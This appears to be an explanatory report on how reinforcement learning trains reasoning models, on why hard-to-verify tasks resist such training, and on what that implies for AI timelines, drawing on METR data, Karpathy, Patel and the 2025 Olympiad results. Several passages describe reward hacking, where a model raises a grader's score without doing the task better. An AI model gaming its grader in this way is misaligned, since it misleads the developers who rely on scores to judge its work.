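# Reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify problems and its effect on AI timelines

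## How reasoning models are trained and what makes a task hard to verify

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and developers adjust the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. RL has brought its clearest gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer program can grade the attempts. Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive depend heavily on how well models do at other work, such as choosing a research direction, where no program can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks that call for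 judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The training loop

RL starts from a model that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by imitating a very large body of text. During RL, the model has no text to copy. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes the process in simple terms as giving the model a problem, letting it try, boosting the successful attempts, suppressing the others, and repeating.

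The training program picks a question and has the model answer it several times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training program compares each reward with the average for that group of attempts. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts slightly more probable in their context and those in below-average attempts slightly less probable.

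*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a popular version of this loop, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The standard method before it trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The direction and strength of each push come from a quantity known as the advantage:

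advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If a share p of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes, so correct attempts get a larger advantage when they are rarer.

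| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The total upward push on correct attempts (their number times the advantage of each) is greatest when half the attempts succeed, so a model learns most from tasks at the edge of its ability.

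In the basic form, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If an attempt reaches a correct answer through partly confused reasoning, training reinforces the confused steps too, and the useful steps stand out only over many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but that requires a grader able to judge steps. To keep training stable, the method gives a token no further credit once its probability has risen past a set multiple of its old value, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

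If the grader gives all eight attempts the same score, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the fraction undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, so the group contributes no reward signal. This happens whether the scores are all 0, all 1 or all 7 out of 10, because RL learns from differences between attempts.

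Even with a perfect grader, all the attempts at a problem often get the same score, which gives them zero advantage. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99 to the eighth power, about 92%. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reported that about 40% of the batch had zero advantage in one agent-training set-up. These attempts also shrink the update, because it averages over the whole batch. If half the attempts have zero advantage, the step is half the size it would be without them. One remedy is to keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does.

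Unequal scores don't guarantee a useful signal either. Suppose a judge gives six essays 7.0 and two essays 7.1. The mean is 7.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, the same as for six wrong answers and two right ones. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If the 0.1-point difference is noise in the judge's scoring, training pushes the model in an arbitrary direction as strongly as it would for a difference between right and wrong answers.

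### Rewards from a program

Before reasoning models, the best-known use of RL on language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on a learned grader. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how people compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Developers usually assume that each response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the function 1/(1 + e^−difference). A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the fitted model is a statistical estimate from noisy and partly subjective data, the model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Raising the grader's score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

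Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a unit test, a numerical match or a formal proof checker. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) contrasts a learned judge with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), an Allen Institute for AI project, introduced the name and trained on maths problems and on instructions that a program can confirm were followed. Other groups had already trained on checked maths answers.

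OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) published a detailed recipe for training a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pre-trained model, without giving it human-written solutions to imitate. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches without being shown how.

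Guo and colleagues qualify that last observation themselves. The pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of its web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. The starting model could therefore already produce plausible solutions some of the time, and RL could select from these. The experiment shows that RL with an exact check can make a model succeed regularly at tasks it previously solved only occasionally. It provides less evidence about skills the model lacked at the start.

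The grader matters so much because training requires so many graded attempts. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, or 512 attempts, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. A program can compare a number with an answer key in a fraction of a second, but an expert who needed ten minutes per attempt would take nearly 890,000 hours, or more than 400 working years, to grade them all.

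Guo and colleagues also ran into the method's limits in the same work. Tests can check code exactly, but they took so long to run that the team did little RL on software engineering tasks and saw no great improvement over DeepSeek's previous model. For writing, the team had no dependable reward. They used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate, and ran RL against a learned reward model for only a few hundred steps because longer runs risked reward hacking. They left "complex, less verifiable problems" to future research.

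RLVR has since moved to the centre of model development. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes a shift of effort from pre-training to later stages of training as pre-training data became saturated. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, whose set-up recent RL training had not targeted. This pattern is what we would expect if RLVR caused the acceleration. However, it is weak evidence about tasks that RL training has not targeted, because WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

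### Degrees of verifiability

Tasks can be hard to verify to different degrees and in several ways. A check may require a lot of expert time or equipment, produce its result late, or be unreliable, passing bad work or failing good work. Competent experts may also disagree about what good work would be. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives a similar list from the trainer's side: agreement on what a good solution is, a check that takes seconds, the capacity to run many checks at once, and a close link between the result and real quality. Wei adds that it helps if the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the environment must be resettable so that a new attempt can start from scratch.

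The placements below are rough, but they give the order.

| Task | What does the checking | Time for a check | Reliability | Expert agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical answer to a contest problem | a program with the answer key | under a second | very high, though a lucky guess passes | complete |
| Program with a test suite | the tests | seconds to hours | as good as the tests' coverage | high |
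| Proof of several pages in ordinary prose | specialists | hours to weeks | high, though referees miss errors | high once they have read it |
| Research plan | senior researchers, or the research itself | an hour for an opinion, months for a result | low, since luck and execution also affect the outcome | often poor |
| Scientific theory | experiments and rival scientists | years to decades | high only after much evidence | may stay poor for a long time |

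A task's place on this scale depends partly on the tools available for checking it, so it can change. Wei points out that work done in advance makes later checks easier, since a program can grade any number of attempts once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Similarly, a prose proof, like those models wrote for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, needs a trained reader, but a proof checker can mechanically accept or reject a proof written in a formal language.

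Checking an answer can take less work than producing it, about the same amount, or more. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Wei also gives examples that are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

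Wei's example of a website seems weaker. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, and Wei holds that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that pages load and photographs appear, but can't easily tell whether the site leaks passwords, fails under heavy traffic, or has code that the next engineer can understand. Many practical tasks are likewise only partly easy to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which the measured performance of AI agents dropped substantially when graders assessed the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

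A task can have a right answer and still be hard to verify, as Toner shows. Whether a certain series of reactions will produce a certain substance has a definite answer that chemists would not dispute, but somebody has to run the reactions in a laboratory to get it. When the task is to write a poem that satisfies a list of constraints, countless poems would do, and a quick inspection settles whether a given one meets the constraints. The poem therefore suits RLVR better than the chemistry does, and *Tulu 3* used tasks of this general type, such as answers that must have a certain length or avoid certain words. The check covers only the constraints, not whether the poem is good.

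### Ungradable tasks and unsolved tasks

When every attempt in a group fails, or when the grader cannot tell the attempts apart, every attempt gets an advantage of zero. The two cases look identical in the training loop, but they are different problems, and confusing them leads to bad forecasts.

If a model solves an exactly checkable task once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, a group of 64 has about 6%, and a group of 1,000 has about 63%. More computing power therefore produces more signal, and the formula gives great weight to a lone success in a large group. Trainers can also get more signal with less computing power by starting with easier problems or a stronger model. Another such method, used in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, has the model continue from the opening part of a known solution during training, then tests it without that help.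 On the hard problems in that study, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made a substantial fraction of the rest learnable.

If a model's success rate is exactly zero, repeated sampling yields no correct answers, regardless of the grader. But the exact check will still detect the first success if a better model produces one. The check doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Wei cites the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons, which Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. A program can confirm that an arrangement fits and compare the outer hexagon's size with the previous best, so it can rank attempts at an open problem.

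None of these remedies helps with a task that lacks a usable grader. Suppose a model writes a thousand research plans and one of them is brilliant. If the grader cannot identify that plan, training cannot reinforce it, and generating more plans won't help. Progress then requires a better grader, or skill that carries over from training on other tasks. A proof of a famous unsolved conjecture can therefore be easier to verify than an everyday memo on what a company should do next.

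### Time horizon, automation of AI research and timelines

The measure of progress that appears most often in this debate is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks against the clock, models attempt the same tasks, and a fitted curve relates a model's success rate to the human time. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of that time, which one can write as

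probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the probability is one half. With b = 1, purely for illustration, success reaches 80% at a quarter of h, so a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than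 someone who knows it well.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists later values of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. The last value is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If it were 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months, still shorter than before, but by less.

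These figures need to be read with caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them so that a program can score them. The time horizon therefore mostly measures performance on easy-to-verify tasks, and a long one does not show that a model can do hard-to-verify work of the same length. By May 2026 METR also considered values above 16 hours unreliable, because its set had too few tasks that long. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*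 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

AI research is automated once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. Forecasters single out this point because such systems could also speed up the development of their successors. Automation requires more than faster progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, but a company can advance that fast while people still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

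A timeline is a probability distribution over the dates at which a stated AI milestone is reached, rather than a single date. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of being reached by the end of 2027, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions a model by one of its researchers of the time until near-full automation of AI research and development. The milestone matters as much as the dates, because two forecasters who give different dates may not disagree. One may expect AI to write nearly all research code by 2028, while the other expects it to run a research programme without people by 2040.

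## The view that missing checks will keep general AI further away

Some forecasters expect AI to become superhuman at tasks with exactly checkable answers long before it can take over most human work. They accept the gains in mathematics and programming, but doubt that these are good evidence of progress in jobs where nobody can score thousands of attempts. General AI would have to do those jobs too, so they expect it later than the results in mathematics alone would suggest.

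### Karpathy's verifiability thesis

Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argues in *Verifiability* (November 2025) that the best predictor of which jobs computers will take over is now whether a program can verify the result. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor was how easily a programmer could write the job down as rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Neural networks don't need those rules, because a developer specifies an objective and training searches for a network that does well on it.

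In his account, AI gets good at what it can practise, and practice requires an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable. Resettable means that each attempt can start afresh, efficient means that a model can make a great many attempts, and rewardable means that an automatic process can score each one. A coding exercise with tests meets all three conditions, but many tasks fail just one. A salary negotiation isn't resettable, because the other side remembers the first offer. A drug trial isn't efficient, because it takes too long. Writing a wedding speech isn't rewardable, because no program can tell which speech would move the guests.

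Karpathy sees two ways a model might learn tasks that are hard to verify. Skill may carry over from other training, which he treats as something to hope for rather than count on, or the model may imitate people, which he considers a weaker method. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. In spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled simple questions while its best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. The voice mode ran on a much older model, however, which makes the contrast weaker evidence for his view.

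Karpathy later qualified his view, according to a summary of his 2026 talk carried by MarketNews, saying that a model's ability at a task depends on how much attention developers give the task in training as well as on whether they can verify it. A model may be poor at something because nobody trained it for that. Dubach also reports, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that Karpathy thinks everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated.

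To get from the order in which AI will master tasks to a timeline, a forecaster also has to assume that transfer and imitation will be slow, and that AI systems good at checkable work won't soon find a way round the problem themselves. In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents able to work like an employee or an intern would take about ten years. But he based the figure largely on intuition from some 15 years in the field, and he was also thinking of other abilities that agents lack, such as remembering what they learn on the job.

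### What an RL loop would have rewarded in the history of science

In a 2026 essay, written before he moved to shorter timelines that November, Patel argued that scientific theories are not easy to verify. They can seem so because instruments confirm or refute their predictions, much as tests pass or fail a program. His main example is the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

The Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see a shift, and Athenian critics rejected the theory. The stars were so far away that the shift was too small to see with the naked eye. Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838, some 2,000 years after Aristarchus.

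The table follows Patel's account and shows how an RL loop would have scored theories on the evidence available at the time. It includes Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth.

| Date | What the grader rewards | Sun at the centre | Earth at the centre | Brahe's compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3rd century BC | agreement with the lack of visible parallax | fails | passes | not yet proposed |
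| 1543 (Copernicus) | accurate planetary positions | lower score | higher score | not yet proposed |
| 1543 | fewer circles in the model | lower score | higher score | not yet proposed |
| 1610 (Galileo) | the observed phases of Venus | passes | fails | passes |
| 1838 (Bessel) | measured parallax | passes | fails | fails |

If a group of eight attempts in the third century BC had seven with the Earth at the centre and one with the Sun, the formula for the advantage would give the Sun-centred attempt −2.65, so training would push the model strongly away from the right answer. In 1543, a grader that scored accuracy or simplicity would also have penalised Copernicus's theory. The one good reason to prefer his theory at the time was that it naturally explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which the older theory had to account for separately. A grader that rewarded this would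 have picked Copernicus's theory, but nobody in 1543 could have known that it was the right grader to use.

Even a quick and correct reward can reinforce an approach that fails on another problem. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit was also off, by 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but never found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy. An RL loop that had rewarded the Neptune prediction would have made the Vulcan prediction more likely. The Vulcan prediction would also have been hard to score, since a planet that nobody can find may be too small to see or hidden by dust.

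The physicist Michael Nielsen gave a more recent example in *Michael Nielsen*, an interview with Patel. In the 1990s, the Pioneer spacecraft were slightly off their expected positions. The cause turned out to be heat radiating unevenly from the craft, and Nielsen loosely estimates that 99.9% of such anomalies have equally mundane causes. If so, a model that attributed every anomaly to a mundane cause could earn a reward on 999 out of 1,000 and miss the one that required a new theory.

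Better measurements can count against a good idea for a while. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are whole numbers. Measurements put chlorine at 35.5, so his followers wondered whether the weights might be simple fractions instead. A more careful measurement gave 35.46, which fit this idea less well. Chemists took most of a century to discover that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element with different weights.

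One reply is that scientists didn't wait for these verdicts. In 1687, a century and a half before Bessel's measurement, Newton explained the orbits of the planets, the fall of objects on Earth and the tides with one theory. People evidently had some way of judging theories sooner, and a model might learn it from their writing or their ratings. Patel asked Nielsen whether developers could build a taste for simple and elegant theories into AI systems. Nielsen was doubtful, because science gets stuck where the methods that worked before stop working.

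That answer works well for scientific revolutions, but most research isn't revolutionary. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 180,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades, at a cost of several billion dollars. Once those structures existed, a program could compare a prediction with the measured shape. Nielsen fairly takes this as a story about collecting data more than about AI, but it also shows how an entire field of science can gain a way to check its answers. Patel's cases are some of the slowest in history, and he draws a suitably narrow conclusion from them, that nobody can easily train an RL loop for big conceptual breakthroughs. This difficulty delays general AI only if general AI has to make such breakthroughs.

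Patel also thinks science needs stubborn people who keep unpopular ideas alive for decades. RL works against this because it pushes a model towards whatever scored above average. Karpathy made the related complaint in his interview that ChatGPT had only about three jokes. Developers could tell separate copies of a model to defend different research programmes, but somebody would still have to decide how long to fund each one.

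### Grindability and the case of computer use

Some tasks are easy to check but still hard to train AI on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another 2026 essay, Patel asks why AI had been so slow to learn to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, when it is easy to check, for example, whether an order went through. He answers that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that many attempts can run in parallel against a replayable copy of it. In Karpathy's terms, the domain has to be resettable and efficient as well as rewardable.

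A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task, each in its own copy of the software, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried to make the same purchase on its site. Developers can build replicas of shops and email services to train on, but Patel considered this too labour-intensive to do at scale. He expected models to improve quickly at using computers once AI could write the replicas.

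AI systems have become much better at using computers. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of mostly short desktop tasks, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, above the 72.4% that gentic.news reports for people. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), published in June, is a much harder test of 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from messy receipts. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The later results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and a leaderboard by Steel.dev.

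| Version of OSWorld 2.0 | System | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Offline subset, August release | GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 65.7% |
| Offline subset, August release | GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 72.6% |
| August release, with modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Only the two middle rows are directly comparable, so the size of the rise since June is uncertain. Still, computer use is no longer an example of a domain where progress is slow, though it partly supports Patel's explanation. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 replica websites, partly because live sites block bots and keep changing their layout, which shows that replicas are feasible for sites such as email, banking and team chat. The work was laborious, however. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, and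 many of the tasks proposed by a language model had unrealistic materials or left openings for reward hacking. It is also unclear whether replicas caused the recent gains, since Patel lists other reasons for the slow start, including a shortage of good visual training data.

*OSWorld 2.0* also helps test the reply that long tasks break into checkable parts. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and less than 12% of the total score depends on a model's judgement. In training, checkpoints like these would separate better attempts from worse ones even when every attempt failed overall. But a model can do well on the parts and still not finish the job. Claude Opus 4.8 earned more than half the points but completed only a fifth of the tasks, and on the longest tasks completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high. The agents handled individual steps well but failed tasks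 by forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived midway, guessing when they should have asked, and not checking their work.

Patel's argument is stronger in domains that nobody can replicate, such as building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. If a developer had copies of a model run 1,000 start-ups at a time and scored each one after five years, it would take about 26,500 years to match the roughly 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek graded to train R1-Zero. The second batch of start-ups would also face different customers and competitors, so it would not really be a second attempt at the same task.

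The score would also teach the model very little. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a minute or a decade, and basic RL applies that score to every step of the attempt. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". Toby Ord, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a model has 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of RL than per hour of pre-training. This is one reason he expects less from scaling up RL.

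A developer wouldn't have to wait five years. Monthly sales would give an earlier signal, and simulated customers could make it possible to rerun the business many times. *OSWorld 2.0* already includes a simulated user who answers an agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. This works when the builder knows how the people being simulated behave. In business or politics, finding out what customers or voters want is a large part of the job, so a simulator good enough to train on would need much of the knowledge the training was supposed to produce.

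AI companies are betting that RL on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will teach models general habits of working through errors and ambiguity, so that a model can learn a new job while doing it. Patel regards this as an open question. He bases his own argument on how badly models learn from few examples, and estimates that during training they are about a millionth as efficient as humans. A model that could learn from a handful of real cases, as people do, wouldn't need simulated environments to practise in.

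### Research taste

Of the abilities that get slow feedback, the most important to forecasters is probably research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. An AI system with good taste could direct AI research as well as carry it out. But a group that commits to a research direction may wait three years to see whether it produces useful results. RL as developers practise it needs many thousands of outcomes, while at three years each, someone who worked on one direction at a time for 40 years would see about 13, all affected by luck and other people's work.

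Nielsen has noticed something similar among programmers he knows. A prototype that used to take them three weeks now takes three hours, and they run short of interesting design ideas, which have no real verification loop. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why faster execution might not speed up research as much as expected.

The figure of 13 outcomes also supports the opposing view. If researchers see so few, they must develop most of their taste in other ways, perhaps from small experiments, criticism by colleagues and the study of past work. Models can get more of all three. AI research is also an easier case than astronomy, because many of its experiments finish within days and produce a number. But a quick result may be a poor guide to lasting value. A technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a model trained on quick results would learn to find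 such techniques.

### A widening gap

Models have continued to improve at hard-to-verify work, which is compatible with this view. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on long projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. On a set of legal assignments, its pass rate was more than double that of Claude Fable 5.2. The legal assignments have detailed requirements, which make them partly checkable, but they are still much harder to check than contest mathematics.

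This view concerns how quickly AI improves on tasks that are easy to check compared with tasks that are hard to check, which is difficult to measure. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, while its score on internal design tasks rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. The gap in points widened, but this is a single pair of models, and a percentage point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other. Now that the mathematics score is close to 100%, further gains in design will narrow the gap in points even if the gap in underlying ability doesn't narrow.

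It also matters who decides which tasks count as verifiable, and when. Computer use seemed to lag until it began to improve. If defenders of the view can classify every improving task as verifiable after the fact, no result could count against them, so the tasks must be sorted before the results are known.

The view predicts that, for groups of tasks fixed in advance, ability will grow faster on tasks with an exact check and a replayable environment than on tasks without them, and that the gap will keep widening for as long as the second group lacks them. A constant gap would not be enough to support the view. Suppose, for illustration, that models have a time horizon of 16 hours on the first group, doubling every 4 months, and of 4 hours on the second, doubling every 12 months. The second group is then 8 months behind. After two years the horizons are 1,024 hours and 16 hours, and the second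 group is 24 months behind. If both had doubled every 4 months, the lag would still be 8 months. The horizon on the second group would take eight years to grow from 4 hours to 1,024 at the slower rate, and less than three years at the faster one.

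## The view that training can be extended to hard-to-verify tasks

Many researchers at AI companies regard the gap between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks as an engineering problem. They agree that RL worked first where a program could score the attempts, but they expect better graders and broader training to bring the same gains to reports, plans and research. If they are right, progress on hard-to-verify tasks will trail progress on easy-to-verify ones by a roughly constant or shrinking lag. The main early public evidence for this view came from a mathematics contest for school students.

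### The 2025 Olympiad result

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets three problems on each of two days and allows four and a half hours per day. Contestants write proofs, and graders mark each one out of seven. A program can mark the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but an Olympiad proof is harder to check because it can run to several pages and one false step can invalidate it.

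On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher (not Jason Wei, who proposed the verifier's law), announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who graded each proof independently and then all agreed on the scores. The model scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Of the 630 human contestants, 26 scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

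*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI emphasized its method more than the medal. Alexander Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and in scaling up the computation a model uses while answering, and said that progress on Olympiad proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that the team had new techniques that made language models much better at hard-to-verify tasks, and that experts need hours to grade an Olympiad proof.

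Google DeepMind reached the same score that month, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Its grading was more independent. Google, unlike OpenAI, had officially entered, and the IMO certified its result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google's model also wrote in ordinary language. The year before, DeepMind had solved four of the six problems with more specialised systems, The Decoder (2025) noted. One of those systems, AlphaProof, wrote in a formal language that a program could check. Google said it had trained the 2025 model with RL on theorem-proving data, among other things, and had given it a collection of good solutions and general tips on Olympiad problems.

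The contest was easier than usual that year. Greg Burnham, who had published predictions about it for Epoch AI, noted that more than 15% of contestants solved the third problem, normally one of the two hardest. That was the highest share in a decade. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results also depend heavily on the conditions, such as whether a team may make many attempts at once and submit only the best. Both companies' systems did explore several approaches in parallel. That makes the comparison with a lone student less fair, but it matters little to whether RL can improve a model's proofs.

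### What OpenAI has said about the method

Alexander Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu gave their fullest account in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The three were the core team, though they relied on OpenAI's wider training infrastructure. The ideas had come together about six months earlier, and the final push took about two months. Some colleagues doubted the technique until it began to improve results on hard-to-verify tasks.

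Hsu told Scientific American that the project had required "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". The team also let the model think for hours instead of minutes and ran several agents in parallel, though Brown declined to explain how the agents worked together. Brown said that the team had avoided methods that worked only for the Olympiad, having spent years on earlier systems that could play only poker or the board game Diplomacy. General techniques can still use specialised data, and Brown acknowledged that the team had collected high-quality mathematics and trained on it.

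OpenAI has not disclosed the source of the reward, the detail that matters most for forecasting. If training was anywhere near as long as R1-Zero's, people can't have graded most of the attempts. That leaves three main possibilities.

| Possible source of the reward | How it fits the team's account | What it would mean for other fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model that grades proofs written in prose | fits Hsu's remark about grading | the method could extend wherever a model grades reliably |
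| A proof checker, after translation into a formal language | fits poorly, since the team chose to work in ordinary language | the method would stay mostly within mathematics |
| Exact checks on other problems, with the skill carrying over to proofs | possible, but leaves Hsu's remark unexplained | the method would depend on transfer |

Later press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, a model that researches another model's answers and then grades them. This would match the first row, but it would not show how accurate the grader was or how well it worked outside mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported criticism of the company's lack of transparency soon after the announcement.

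The team used a lot of computation on the sixth problem, and the model returned "no answer" instead of a plausible false proof. Alexander Wei called this ability to recognise failure one of the early signs of progress. A grader needs a similar ability, because it also has to tell a finished proof from one with a gap. However, a single abstention can't show how often the model would accept a bad proof of its own.

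Longer thinking also makes models slower to test. Brown pointed out that a model that thinks for 1,500 hours, or about two months, takes that long to test. Running more tests in parallel doesn't shorten the wait. Even with a perfect grader, then, very long tasks would slow down developers' experiments.

### Whether a proof is hard to verify

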